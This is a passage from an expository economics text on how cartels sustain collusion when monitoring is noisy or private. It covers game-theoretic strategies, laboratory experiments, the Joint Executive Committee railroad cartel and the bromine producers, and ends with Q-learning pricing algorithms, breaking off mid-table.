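In 1997 Tadashi Sekiguchi found a way to make a bad signal believable by giving each party a reason to doubt the other from the beginning. Before the first period, each party privately chooses between grim trigger and permanent defection, using set probabilities. A party that sees a bad signal then has to consider that the other may be a permanent defector.

The parties will randomize only if both choices are equally good for them. When g and ℓ are equal and each signal is wrong with probability ε, Dvorak and Fehrler's formula for the probability of choosing grim trigger becomes

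π = g(1 − δ(1 − ε)²)/(δ(1 − 2ε)).

In the example, π is 0.74. After a bad signal in the first period, A thinks there is a 76 per cent chance that B is a permanent defector. The chance that B will cooperate in the next period is only 22 per cent, instead of 90, so A does better by punishing.

Doubt lowers the parties' payoffs, though. The chance that both parties start out cooperating is only 55 per cent, and when they do, a misreading ends their cooperation after about five periods on average. Each party's average payoff is 0.59.

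The scheme as it stands also fails for patient parties. At a discount factor of 0.9, π falls to 0.19, because a patient party has so much to gain from cooperation that it will cooperate even when the other probably isn't cooperating. If such a party sees one bad signal after a long run of good ones, it still puts the chance that the other is cooperating at 42 per cent, well above π, so it ignores the signal. The parties can get round this by splitting their relationship into seven separate games, with periods 1, 8, 15 and so on as one game, periods 2, 9, 16 and so on as another, and the rest divided the same way. In each game the next move is seven periods away, which lowers the effective discount factor to 0.48 and brings the parties' average payoff to 0.66, but the arrangement seems impractical for a business relationship.

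### Reporting what each party saw

Parties who can talk can tell each other what they saw. Olivier Compte showed in 1998 how this could support cooperation, as did Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima in a separate paper that year. Once they have all reported, everyone knows whether to punish, and nobody has to start punishing alone.

Parties need a reason to report their signals truthfully. If B's report of a bad signal leads both parties to defect for a while, B loses by making the report and will keep quiet. If the report instead leads A to pay B a fine, B will report bad signals that it never saw. B's report therefore has to change A's payoff without changing B's own. This is easy with three parties, because A can pay its fine to C.

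Two parties have to cancel the accuser's gain in some other way. In the appendix to the published version of their paper, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) use punishments in which the accused cooperates while the accuser defects. With a temptation of 0.5, this gives the accuser an extra 0.5. If both parties then defect in the following period with a probability of 56 per cent, the accuser loses that 0.5 on average, at a discount factor of 0.9, and so neither gains nor loses by making the accusation. The accused loses 1.5 in the first period and another 0.5 on average in the second.

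An accuser with no stake has no reason to lie, but it also has no reason to make sure its report is accurate. Kandori and Matsushima found that when signals are correlated, the parties can check one report against another and make honesty strictly the better choice. Some parties can also back their reports with records. Mouraviev (2006), in *Private Observation, Tacit Collusion and Collusion with Communication*, gives the example of the choline chloride cartel, whose members met every six months to compare sales and verified the figures through a trade association.

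Such meetings leave evidence for the authorities, so firms in Mouraviev's model risk a fine whenever they meet. They can't fake the records they share. If the fine isn't too large, meeting is the best policy for firms of intermediate patience. Very patient firms can deter every kind of cheating without meeting. Impatient firms are tempted mainly by cheating so blatant that the market price reveals it.

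Mouraviev also points out that the 1998 papers don't establish how much talking helps. Compte, Kandori and Matsushima proved that parties who talk can cooperate, but they couldn't work out everything that silent parties could achieve.

### Tit-for-tat after one misreading

A party could also respond to what it saw without asking what the other party saw. Under tit-for-tat, the best-known rule of this kind, a party cooperates in the first period and then copies the other party's last action. If neither party makes a mistake, two tit-for-tat players cooperate forever. The table shows what happens when A misreads B's cooperation in period 1 as defection and both parties read every later action correctly.

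| Period | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates |
| 2 | defects | cooperates |
| 3 | cooperates | defects |
| 4 | defects | cooperates |

Each party is now punishing the other for its last punishment. In every period one gets 1.5 and the other gets −0.5, an average of 0.5 instead of 1. The alternation lasts until one of them makes another mistake. If B misreads A's defection as cooperation, both cooperate in the next period, but if A again misreads B's cooperation as defection, both defect.

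As a result, the players cooperate only half the time in the long run, however rare the errors are. Reducing the error rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent means fewer mistakes, but each bout of retaliation lasts about 50 periods instead of five.

### How much to forgive

Generous tit-for-tat breaks the cycle by sometimes ignoring a bad signal. A party that follows it cooperates after every good signal and with probability f after a bad one. The right value of f depends on the payoffs.

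When g and ℓ are equal in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a party's own payoff by g and raises the other party's by 1 + g. Suppose B plays generous tit-for-tat and A defects once.

1. A saves g now.
2. The chance that B sees a bad signal rises from ε to 1 − ε, an increase of 1 − 2ε.
3. After a bad signal, B defects with probability 1 − f, which costs A 1 + g in the next period.
4. Nothing later changes, because B responds only to its latest signal.

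A's expected loss is therefore δ(1 − 2ε)(1 − f)(1 + g). Defection doesn't pay as long as this is at least g, so the most that B can forgive is

f = 1 − g/(δ(1 − 2ε)(1 + g)).

With a temptation of 0.5, a discount factor of 0.9 and an error rate of 10 per cent, f is 0.54. Two parties who use this value cooperate 93 per cent of the time in the long run. If both start by cooperating, their average payoff is 0.94, compared with 0.68 under ordinary tit-for-tat. A misreading now leads to retaliation less than half the time, and the chance of five retaliations in a row is about 2 per cent.

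The next table gives the largest workable f for other temptations and error rates, again with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Temptation g | 1% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.07 | none |

In the table, parties forgive less as their signals get noisier, even though more of the defections they think they see never happened. Noise makes defection harder to tell from compliance, so a party has to react to more of its bad signals to maintain the same deterrence.

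If one party forgives too often, the other does best by defecting. In the first example, if B forgives 70 per cent of bad signals instead of 54, A still gains 0.5 from a defection but loses only 0.32 on average as a result. A then gets 1.14 if it defects in every period and 0.96 if it always cooperates.

Too little forgiveness also fails, because it makes the parties unwilling to retaliate. If B forgives only 30 per cent of bad signals, A loses 0.76 on average from a defection. A then does better by cooperating in every period, including those in which its own rule tells it to retaliate. Tit-for-tat is the extreme case, since it never forgives and so deters even the defections that each party would need to make to punish the other.

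### Strategies that work whatever the other party saw

At exactly f = 0.54, A gets the same payoff from cooperating as from defecting, whatever B saw, so A doesn't have to guess B's signal. After a bad signal, A is indifferent between punishing and not punishing and is willing to do what the rule says, so the unravelling that ruined grim trigger can't start.

Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki built equilibria on this idea in 2002, and Michele Piccione did so in the same year. Theorists call them belief-free. When g and ℓ differ, the right response to a signal also depends on the party's own last action. Dvorak and Fehrler's appendix gives the discount factor that such equilibria need when a party looks back only one period:

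δ ≥ φ/(1 − 2ε + (1 − ε)φ − εψ),

where φ is the larger of g and ℓ, and ψ is the smaller. In the example this comes to 0.42.

The formula for a single *public* signal also gives a payoff of 0.94 when the false-alarm rate is 10 per cent and the detection rate is 90 per cent. So with these payoffs, the parties lose nothing by seeing separate signals, provided they forgive by exactly the right amount.

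That proviso is the weakness, because a party that never loses by cooperating may as well stop retaliating altogether, and the other party can then exploit it. Dvorak and Fehrler report Yuval Heller's (2017) result that no known cooperative equilibrium without communication is evolutionarily stable, meaning able to withstand small numbers of players who behave differently. Equilibria in which parties truthfully report their signals can be stable, because the public reports allow strict incentives to cooperate. Compte and Postlewaite, whom Dvorak and Fehrler quote, called the equilibria without communication "unrealistically complex and fragile".

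The most general positive result is in Sugaya's *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (2022). Like Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin's theorem for public signals, it is a folk theorem, a result about what sufficiently patient players can achieve. It covers almost all two-player games with private signals, provided each player's signal can take enough different values, and it requires neither communication nor a public lottery. His earlier paper, *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (2012), relied on communication between the players.

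The theorem settles what is possible in principle, which was long in doubt. As late as 2005, Kosenok wrote that folk theorems generally failed under private monitoring. But the theorem doesn't give firms a practical rule to follow. It shows only that a suitable strategy exists once the discount factor is close enough to 1, and parties who see only "good" or "bad" may have too few different signals for it to apply. Generous tit-for-tat achieves less but is simple enough for a person to remember.

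### What people do when moves go wrong

We can compare these amounts with how much people forgave in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012), an experiment with 384 subjects at Harvard. A subject who cooperated lost c points and gave the partner b points. After each round there was a 7 in 8 chance of another. In the main treatments, a computer reversed each chosen move with probability 1/8. Both players saw the resulting moves, but neither could tell whether the other's move was intended. The signal was therefore public, and the errors were in carrying out moves, not in observing them.

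The experimenters measured leniency, which means continuing to cooperate after the partner's first defection, and forgiveness, which means returning to cooperation after having punished. The figures come from the last four games of each session.

| b/c | Error rate | Cooperation | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 32% | 17% or 29% | 15% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
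| 4 | 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 4 | 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |

(The paper gives 17 per cent in its text and 29 per cent in a table for leniency in the first row.)

Permanent defection is the only equilibrium when b/c is 1.5. The formula for generous tit-for-tat, which applies to these errors too, also allows no cooperation at that ratio. It allows forgiveness of up to 24, 39 and 62 per cent at ratios of 2, 2.5 and 4. The subjects' leniency jumped roughly where cooperation becomes possible, but did not rise further with the ratio.

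Few of them were playing generous tit-for-tat, however. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which strategies best explained the choices, and found that most lenient subjects waited for a second or third defection rather than forgiving at random. "Tit-for-two-tats", which retaliates only after two defections in a row, was common at the two higher ratios, as were versions of grim trigger that punished only after two or three bad rounds. In a questionnaire, many subjects said they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt the first time. Waiting for a second defection is like reviewing several signals before punishing, but with a very short review.

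Whether this mildness raised a subject's score depended on the ratio. At a ratio of 4, tit-for-two-tats would earn 29.7 points a game given what the other subjects were doing, compared with 29.0 for tit-for-tat, 24.0 for ordinary grim trigger and 21.0 for permanent defection. At a ratio of 1.5 the order reverses, and permanent defection would earn 3.7 points and tit-for-two-tats 1.5.

Even at a ratio of 4, an estimated 23 per cent of subjects always defected. Many of them had hardly ever tried cooperating, so they could not learn what it would have earned them.

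A player can exploit tit-for-two-tats by alternating between defection and cooperation, which never triggers punishment. The strategy is not an equilibrium in any of the treatments. At a ratio of 4, a subject who defected in the first round and then played tit-for-two-tats would have done about 0.2 per cent better, but the experimenters found nobody doing so. Lenient subjects did well partly because nobody set out to exploit them, which may not hold among players with more practice or more at stake.

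There was no sign that anyone used "win-stay, lose-shift", theorists' favourite remedy, even though it is an equilibrium at a ratio of 4. Under this strategy, a player cooperates if both made the same move last time and defects otherwise. One mistake then leads to a single round of mutual defection, after which both go back to cooperating. But the strategy requires players to cooperate just after both have defected, which probably strikes most people as foolish.

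Kindness doesn't seem to explain the results either. After the main games, the subjects decided how much money to give to a stranger, and the generous ones were no more lenient than the rest. According to FORRT's page on *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the experiment in 2016.

### When noise made people harsher

Evans and Sesmero (2022), in *Noisy Payoffs in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found nearly the opposite. Moves always went through as chosen, but each subject's payoff included a random amount between −24 and 24, and subjects had to infer their partner's move from that payoff. They cooperated less than subjects in a treatment without noise. Subjects who could see everything mostly played tit-for-tat, while those with noisy payoffs turned to permanent defection and grim trigger.

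Harsher payoffs can't explain the difference. The temptation was about 0.52, between the values in Fudenberg and colleagues' two most favourable treatments, and the chance of another round was higher, at 90 per cent.

The kind of noise is a more likely explanation. When a computer reverses moves, a subject sees that the partner defected and only has to decide whether to excuse it. With noisy payoffs, the subject doesn't know whether the partner defected. A defector may also hope to go unnoticed, and Evans and Sesmero think this weakened the threat of punishment. They add that permanent defectors never cooperate by accident in their game, whereas they sometimes do when a computer reverses moves.

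Yet subjects in this experiment could sometimes be certain that their partner had defected. Before the random amount was added, a subject who cooperated received 48 if the partner cooperated and 13 if not. With the random amount, cooperation by both gave at least 24, so a cooperator who received less could be sure that the partner had defected. Subjects who punished only after payoffs below 24 would have caught 73 per cent of defections against a cooperating player, and would never have punished a cooperator. Kosenok's firms use the same kind of certainty. The subjects may therefore have had less trouble with a lack of information than with seeing how to use it.

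### Private signals and conversation in the laboratory

In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) kept the game the same but showed some subjects exact past actions, some a noisy public signal and some noisy private signals. Subjects sustained cooperation in all three cases, including the private one, where grim trigger should unravel. When signals were noisy, subjects used more complex and more lenient strategies, which reduced the damage from the noise. In the 2015 working-paper version, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette also reported that subjects with private signals were less forgiving than those with public ones.

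Dvorak and Fehrler ran a similar comparison with 458 subjects in Konstanz and found much less cooperation. Each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, and signals were wrong 10 per cent of the time. In the last three games, only 43 per cent of subjects with private signals cooperated in the first round, compared with 28 per cent of those with public signals. Even with perfect monitoring, only 38 per cent did.

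The payoffs probably account for most of the gap between the two studies. In Dvorak and Fehrler's game, the temptation was 1 and the loss from cooperating alone was 2. They calculated what share of the other subjects would have to play grim trigger for it to do as well as permanent defection. With private signals, the share was 77 per cent in their own game and 13 or 43 per cent in Aoyagi and colleagues', depending on the amount of noise. People seem to cooperate when they would lose little by being wrong about their partner. Neither study found that the type of monitoring by itself made much difference to how often people cooperated.

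The Konstanz subjects did not play as the belief-free theory prescribes. For these payoffs, the theory requires a party that has just cooperated to ignore half its bad signals. Subjects with private signals and no chance to talk came close, ignoring 43 per cent. But the theory also requires a party that has just defected to return to cooperation after every good signal, and subjects did so only 10 per cent of the time.

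Conversation affected cooperation far more. Some pairs could chat on screen for two minutes before the first round, and others could also chat for 40 seconds before each later round. The opening chat alone raised cooperation by 53 percentage points under perfect monitoring, 39 with public signals and 44 with private ones.

Under noise, the effect of a single chat wore off. Over 11 rounds cooperation fell by 31 points with public signals and 35 with private ones, but by only 10 under perfect monitoring. Pairs who could chat before every round lost 8 points with public signals and less than 1 with private ones. They also became more lenient. With private signals, those who had just cooperated ignored 73 per cent of bad signals. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) puts the share of lenient and forgiving strategies in Dvorak and Fehrler's published results at 94 to 100 per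 cent when subjects could chat before every round.

Dvorak and Fehrler also categorized what the subjects wrote. Roughly half proposed that both should cooperate, but very few discussed what to do after a bad signal, which may be why cooperation decayed when the subjects couldn't talk again.

Subjects exchanged private signals, as Compte, Kandori and Matsushima's theories suggest. They reported 45 per cent of the bad signals they received, and 86 per cent of their reports of bad signals were true. But the reports rarely led to coordinated punishment. After a first bad signal, subjects compared what they had seen, expressed disappointment and occasionally accused each other of cheating, but most then went on cooperating.

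## Whether price wars in real cartels fit the theory

*Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?* (Levenstein 1996) points out that, on a price chart, Green and Porter's price wars would look much like the collapses Stigler had in mind. Telling the two apart requires looking at more than price movements.

| | Price war as punishment | Price war as collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Had anyone cheated? | No, or only by mistake | Yes, secretly |
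| What set it off? | A signal that cheating would have made more likely | The spread or discovery of cheating |
| Did the risk of war make cheating unprofitable? | Yes | No |
| What came afterwards? | The old agreement | A new agreement, a merger or open competition |

### How Porter found the railroads' price wars

The Joint Executive Committee was a legal cartel of American railroads that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast in the 1880s. It began with three members and later had as many as five. The railroads hired a consultant, Albert Fink, who announced an official rate every week and had people count the loaded cars leaving Chicago. They therefore knew how much grain each of them carried, but they couldn't see whether a rival was giving shippers secret discounts.

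The trade press occasionally reported price wars. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, looked for them in 328 weeks of official rates and shipments, from January 1880 to April 1886. He distrusted the press reports, so he also estimated a version of his model that treated collusion as an unobserved variable, on in some weeks and off in others.

1. One equation describes demand. Shippers send less grain by rail when the rate is high, and also when the Great Lakes are free of ice, because ships are cheaper.
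2. Another equation describes the rate. It depends on how much grain the railroads carry, which affects their costs, on which lines are operating, and on whether the switch is on. Collusion raises the rate by a fixed percentage.
3. Porter chose the values that made the observed rates and shipments most likely, including the size of the collusive increase.
4. He then classed each week as collusive or not, according to which explained its figures better.

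The estimated rate was about 72 per cent higher in collusive weeks, and Porter rejected the hypothesis that changes in demand and costs alone explained the data. Porter's method assumes that random shocks follow a bell curve. Without that assumption, Ellison told his students, one can't distinguish two price levels from a single level with oddly distributed shocks. This probably matters little here, because the official rate fell from 35 cents per 100 pounds to 16 in a single week at the start of the first war.

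Porter's method classed 246 weeks (75 per cent) as collusive, while the press reports give 203 (62 per cent). Yearly figures in a 2013 article by Mariuzzo and Walsh, *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, show that the two disagree about at least 57 weeks, more than the 43-week difference between the totals. The yearly differences partly cancel in the totals, because Porter estimated 26 collusive weeks for 1885 when the press reported 12, but 41 for 1882 when the press reported 48.

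Mariuzzo and Walsh found another record in an 1893 Senate report, which classes a week as collusive if the cartel charged the rate recommended to all railroads. By that measure, 251 weeks, or 77 per cent, were collusive. This is close to Porter's figure but doesn't independently confirm it, because both measures mostly pick out the weeks when the official rate was low. Both show that the rate moved between two levels, but not why it moved.

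It is even unclear how collusive the high price level was. If the railroads priced at cost during wars, Porter's estimates put their mark-up in "collusive" weeks at about 34% of a monopolist's, according to Ellison's lecture slides, *Dynamic Competition*. That is roughly what three Cournot competitors would charge without any agreement. Ellison's own estimates, which account for demand shocks persisting from week to week, put it at 85%.

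### What set the wars off

Porter modelled each week separately, so he didn't test whether price wars were continuous episodes that followed suspicious events. Ellison (1994) tested this in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*. In his estimates, a collusive week had a 97 per cent chance of being followed by another, and a week of war had a 93 per cent chance of being followed by more war. Collusion therefore lasted about 38 weeks on average and a war about 14, not far from the 40 and ten in Green and Porter's example.

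The evidence on triggers is weaker. Ellison built four possible triggers from the railroads' traffic. Three measured whether one railroad had an unusually large share, which might mean it was cheating. The fourth measured whether one had an unusually small share, which might mean its rivals were cheating. Mariuzzo and Walsh report that he found little support for any of them. Ellison is slightly more positive in his slides, where he lists an unusually large share as a cause of wars but calls its statistical significance only marginal.

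Unexpected changes in demand also predicted wars, but Ellison's teaching materials conflict on the direction. One slide lists unexpectedly low demand as the cause, but in the lecture he said that high demand made wars more likely. Green and Porter's original model predicts wars after weak demand, because weak demand lowers the price that the firms watch. The railroads watched traffic instead, and unexpectedly heavy traffic could mean that a railroad had secretly cut its rate. The theory can fit either result, depending on which signal the firms are assumed to watch, so finding that demand shocks matter tests it only weakly.

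Mariuzzo and Walsh measured surprises more directly, by comparing the price of corn in New York with the price the futures market had predicted. Price wars tended to follow unexpected rises. A typical unexpected rise increased the chance of instability the following week by about three percentage points, or by about 15 if such rises continued. None of Ellison's four triggers was statistically significant in their data either. Mariuzzo and Walsh suggest that a railroad that earned little from a boom in grain prices would suspect its rivals of cheating. That is plausible, but in Green and Porter's model, firms keep colluding when demand is high.

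The theory also requires the threat of war to outweigh the gain from cheating. Here the estimates point the other way. Ellison told his students that a railroad could have gained perhaps 10 per cent in market share by cheating, while raising the chance of a war by only a few per cent, so it would have done better to cheat. He offered several possible reasons:

- Fink may have been too slow to start wars, in which case the railroads did have a reason to cheat.
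- Fink may have used a stronger trigger that Ellison's variables captured only roughly.
- Some wars may have begun before the official rate fell, so that the data give the wrong starting week.

With only eight to 11 price wars to study, more sophisticated statistics can do little to distinguish among these explanations. Ellison found signs of secret discounts: weeks when traffic was suspiciously heavy for the official rate. If he is right, at least some of the railroads were cheating, which no firm does in the equilibrium of Green and Porter's model.

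Later researchers have often estimated the trigger by assuming that a cartel's punishments are strong enough to deter cheating. Ellison regrets not having tried this. The method might well locate the trigger more accurately, but it couldn't show whether the punishments deterred cheating, because it assumes they did.

There is better evidence that the railroads cared about future profits. Mariuzzo and Walsh found that, for the same amount of traffic, the railroads' margins in stable weeks were higher when demand was about to grow than when it was about to shrink. A cartel held together by the fear of losing future profits should behave this way, since its members have more to lose just before a boom. This supports the idea that a threat of punishment held the cartel together, but it doesn't show what would have triggered the punishment.

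### Other explanations for the railroads' wars

Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner proposed in 1986 that a cartel may lower its prices during a boom even with perfect monitoring. As Levenstein and Suslow (2006) summarize the argument in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, high demand increases the gain from cheating today, so the cartel has to lower its price to remove the temptation.

Suppose two firms split the customers equally, and either could take them all by undercutting slightly. The monopoly price yields a combined profit of 100 in a normal period and 200 in a boom, when there are twice as many customers. Half of all periods are booms. A firm that undercut the monopoly price in a boom would gain 100 at once. With a discount factor of 0.55, losing its share of all future monopoly profits would cost it only about 92. The firms therefore have to lower their price in booms until their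 combined profit is about 157. An observer might call this a price war, although no firm has cheated or is punishing another.

Ellison found little evidence of this pattern among the railroads. The surprise booms that Mariuzzo and Walsh identified seem to fit it better. But in the simplest version of the theory, the price should recover as soon as demand returns to normal, and the railroads' price wars went on for months.

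The lakes may explain some of the rate cuts. Lobato and Walsh (1994), in *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, found that the railroads tended to lower their rates in winter as the reopening of the lakes approached. New railroads and unexpected demand shocks also mattered. But Mariuzzo and Walsh found that the approaching reopening lowered margins without making a price war significantly more likely. Some of these cuts may therefore have been seasonal pricing by a cartel that was still colluding.

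Another possibility is that the railroads were too short of cash to care about the future. A heavily indebted firm may need money today to avoid bankruptcy, which has the same effect as a low discount factor. *The JEC Revisited* compares the railroads with the express-delivery cartel of the same period, whose members were all creditors and whose agreement never broke down. The comparison is suggestive, but the two cartels may have differed in many ways besides debt.

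Levenstein thinks it is reasonable to see the railroads' price wars as collapses of the kind Stigler described. The railroads had large debts, disloyal customers and new competitors, and Fink himself called the arrangement a "house of cards". Not all of their price-cutting was secret. The Canadian-owned Chicago and Grand Trunk openly slashed its rates to win a larger share of the livestock traffic, and the trouble ended after arbitrators agreed with it. Nobody had misread a signal in this case, but a record of official rates would show much the same fall and recovery as if someone had.

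### What the bromine makers wrote to each other

Levenstein read the contracts, letters and internal memoranda of bromine producers, so we don't have to infer their motives from prices. The producers colluded during most of the 30 years before the First World War. Bromine was used mainly in sedatives. In the United States, about a dozen small firms near the Ohio River made it and sold it through two large chemical companies, Mallinckrodt and Powers & Weightman. The two companies had an understanding with a German cartel that each side would keep to its own continent. Herbert Dow, who founded the Dow Chemical Company, entered the industry in the 1890s with a cheaper process.

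The industry was at peace about 80 per cent of the time. Levenstein classified the main cause of each of its six price wars.

| War | How it began | Main cause | Total fall in price | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1886–87 | Germans cut prices to force American firms out of Europe | Bargaining | 6.0% | 22 |
| 1888 | Germans believed Americans were exporting to Europe again | Monitoring | 4.4% | 12 |
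| 1891–92 | Contracts expired during a dispute over new terms | Bargaining | 39.4% | 82 |
| 1902 | Dow signed up rival distributors | Monitoring | 43.2% | 6 |
| 1903 | Dow tried to raise the price and others refused | Bargaining | 0% | 21 |
| 1905–08 | Germans retaliated for Dow's sales in Europe | Bargaining | 56.7% | 201 |

In a bargaining war, a firm breaks the agreement openly because it wants better terms. The longest such war began when the Germans offered bromides in New York at half the going price. Dow later wrote that the Germans had "a species of Queensbury rules", under which a firm was entitled in a truce to whatever share of customers it could win in a fight. Each side therefore had a reason to keep fighting. The war ended with a new agreement, under which Dow left Europe in return for up to $32,000 a year.

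Monitoring problems caused two wars, which took up 18 of the 344 weeks of fighting. These were the two shortest wars, but only the one in 1888 was mild, although Levenstein describes such wars as both short and mild. In 1902 the price fell by 43 per cent, more than in any other war except the last. It first fell by 9 per cent and kept falling for six weeks, whereas she writes that prices in these wars fell once and then stayed put. Elsewhere she acknowledges that prices spiralled that year, and suggests that the firms had no agreed reference price to prevent misunderstandings. As she says, neither war drove the price down to the Cournot level, which she estimates at about 21 cents a pound. The lowest price in 1902 was 25 cents.

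One could also dispute whether the war of 1902 belongs in this group. Mallinckrodt and Powers & Weightman cut their prices when their contract with Dow expired. They did so because they expected Dow to undercut them, which would no longer have broken a contract.

Neither side in the two monitoring wars seems to have meant to cheat, which fits an important part of the theory. But the firms fought because they suspected each other, and they stopped after letters cleared up the misunderstanding. In Green and Porter's model, firms know from the start that everyone has complied, so such letters would give them no new information and no reason to stop fighting.

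Someone with only price data would probably misread several of these wars. In both of the first two, prices fell slightly and then recovered in almost the same way, but one war was an open attempt to win a market and the other was a misunderstanding. The steep fall of 1902 looks like a collapse, but the firms were cooperating again within six weeks. Output data might not help, because a firm may sell more to cheat, to punish a cheat or to force a new bargain.

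The letters do show that threats influenced what the firms did. In 1896 Dow's firm could make over 350,000 pounds a year, and it considered leaving the arrangement that restricted its sales. It signed a new contract for only 200,000, largely because it believed that the two chemical companies had 800,000 pounds in storage and would flood the market. Its treasurer warned that in a fight they would come out "with feathers gone, minus a leg, wings broken". No price war followed, so this successful threat does not show up in the price record.

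When the First World War broke out, the Germans could no longer retaliate against Dow. On 3 August 1914, he offered bromides to two British firms. Two days later, he raised his price without telling the Germans, for the first time since 1908.

So the archive is much stronger evidence that fear of a price war sustains collusion than that cartels regularly fight wars over false alarms. The bromine producers also learned to avoid such wars. Their 1908 agreement provided for price wars as a punishment, but they never used them. When they suspected cheating, they tried to identify the culprit, sometimes by chemical analysis of the bromides, and settled the matter with a bank transfer.

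Other industries offer a few closer matches to Green and Porter's model. Levenstein cites Naomi Lamoreaux's history of American manufacturing, in which the International Paper Company cut its price sharply in 1905 after its sales dropped, and high prices soon returned. But this was a dominant firm disciplining its smaller rivals rather than a group of equals following a common rule. In their wider survey, Levenstein and Suslow found that new competitors and bargaining problems broke up cartels more often than cheating did.

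### Cheating that went unpunished

Real cartels often don't punish the cheating they detect, although the models discussed so far also predict that they always will. *Price Cutting and Business Stealing in Imperfect Cartels* (Bernheim and Madsen, 2014) draws on a review of 22 European Commission rulings from 2000 to 2005. The reviewers classed nine of the cartels as discordant, meaning their members frequently quarrelled and broke the agreement, and only six as running smoothly throughout.

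Between 1991 and 1996, members of the cartel in nucleotides, a type of flavour enhancer, repeatedly complained at meetings that other members were undercutting them. Each time, the cartel set a new price and urged everyone to respect it. The citric acid cartel held special sessions about one member, Jungbunzlauer, but apparently never changed the arrangement in response. In the American Sugar Institute of the 1920s, members caught using a disguised discount apologized and stopped. The institute then banned that kind of discount, and members invented another.

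Green and Porter's theory can explain a discount that a salesman gives against the firm's orders, but not one that the firm intends. Bernheim and Madsen propose that a cartel may tolerate deliberate cheating within limits. In their model, each firm has a home market that it can serve more cheaply than its rivals can, and the firms are patient enough to collude but not to always keep to the monopoly price. They aim for that price but also recognize a lower floor. A firm that charges the floor price at home is safe from its rivals. If it charges more, a rival may sometimes take its customers. The rival goes unpunished if its price is also above the floor, but faces harsh punishment if its price is at or below it.

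One could test the theory by checking whether cartels punish only the deepest price cuts, those below some floor. But the floor may be a tacit understanding, and if a researcher infers it from the cuts that went unpunished, the theory will fit automatically.

The evidence of forbearance should also be treated with caution. The lysine and citric acid cartels required members that sold more than their quotas to buy from the others, so a firm that won customers by undercutting might have had to pay for it later, even if nobody punished the price cut itself. And much of the testimony comes from accused firms, which have an interest in presenting their cartel as a failure. Archer Daniels Midland, Ajinomoto and other lysine producers all told the European Commission that they hadn't really carried out their agreements.

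## Pricing algorithms that learn to punish

Economists who study real cartels have to infer the members' strategies from prices, official rulings and letters. Pricing algorithms are easier to examine, because a researcher can read an algorithm's whole strategy from a table, force its rival to cheat and see how it responds. Several teams have used such experiments to test whether algorithms that nobody told to collude will start price wars like those in Green and Porter's model.

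### How Q-learning works

Most of these experiments use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can recognize and a column for each action. Each cell holds an estimate of the total discounted profit from taking that action now and the best available actions afterwards. After each period the program updates one cell:

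new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next situation).

The learning rate α is the weight the program gives its latest experience when it updates a cell. Suppose a cell holds 200,000, the program has just earned 11,000, and the best value in the row for the new situation is 205,000. With a discount factor of 0.95, the new estimate is 11,000 + 0.95 × 205,000 = 205,750. If α is 0.15, the cell moves 15% of the way towards that estimate, to about 200,860.

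The program usually takes the action with the highest value in the current row, but sometimes picks one at random to learn about actions that look worse. Random choices become rarer over time. In the experiment described next, they make up 37 per cent of choices after 250,000 periods and 2 per cent after a million. Nothing in the program refers to rivals, agreements or punishment.

### Two algorithms in Green and Porter's market

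In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues ran the first test of Q-learning in a market with noisy monitoring. Two firms choose one of 15 output levels between 70 and 105. The price is a demand level, either 290 or 310 with equal probability, minus their total output. At the Cournot output of 100 each firm earns 10,000 on average, and at the collusive output of 75 it earns 11,250. Each firm's program sees only the last period's price. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions and ended each one when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

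The table shows the profit gain, which is 0 per cent if the firms earn Cournot profits and 100 per cent if they collude fully.

| What the programs see | Fixed demand | Demand of 290 or 310 | Demand from 250 to 350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms' past outputs | 84% | 80% | 84% |
| Only the past price | 90% | 76% | 72% |

The comparison between 80 and 76 per cent understates the harm from noise. Programs that see only the price do better when demand is fixed, possibly because they have a smaller table to fill in (555 cells instead of 3,375). Random demand lowers their profit gain by 13 points, compared with 4 points for programs that see both outputs. Calvano and colleagues attribute the difference, about 9 points, to imperfect monitoring. The same calculation gives about 18 points for the wider swings in demand (they put it at 17), although the programs in that test also had more output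 levels to choose from.

High profits alone don't show that the programs punish each other, since they might not have learned that they could earn more by raising output. The researchers therefore forced one program to produce more for a single period. The other raised its output in response, and both then gradually returned to their earlier output. The response was harsher when demand was low, because the price then fell to a level that low demand alone could not explain.

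*Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (2021) adds the condition that the algorithms have enough time to finish learning. That can take millions of periods, which a firm could probably run only in a simulation.

### How a punishment can end without a clock

Green and Porter's firms end a price war after a fixed number of periods, so they have to remember when it began. A program that stores only the last price can't do this. If it produced the Cournot output after any price below a trigger, the price would stay below the trigger and the war would never end.

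The programs' strategies avoid this problem because their output rises smoothly as the last price falls. Suppose each firm produces 87.5 units when the last price was 125, plus 0.4 units for each unit the price was below 125. Demand stays at its average of 300. The table shows what happens if firm B produces 100 units once.

| Period | A's output | B's output | Price | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
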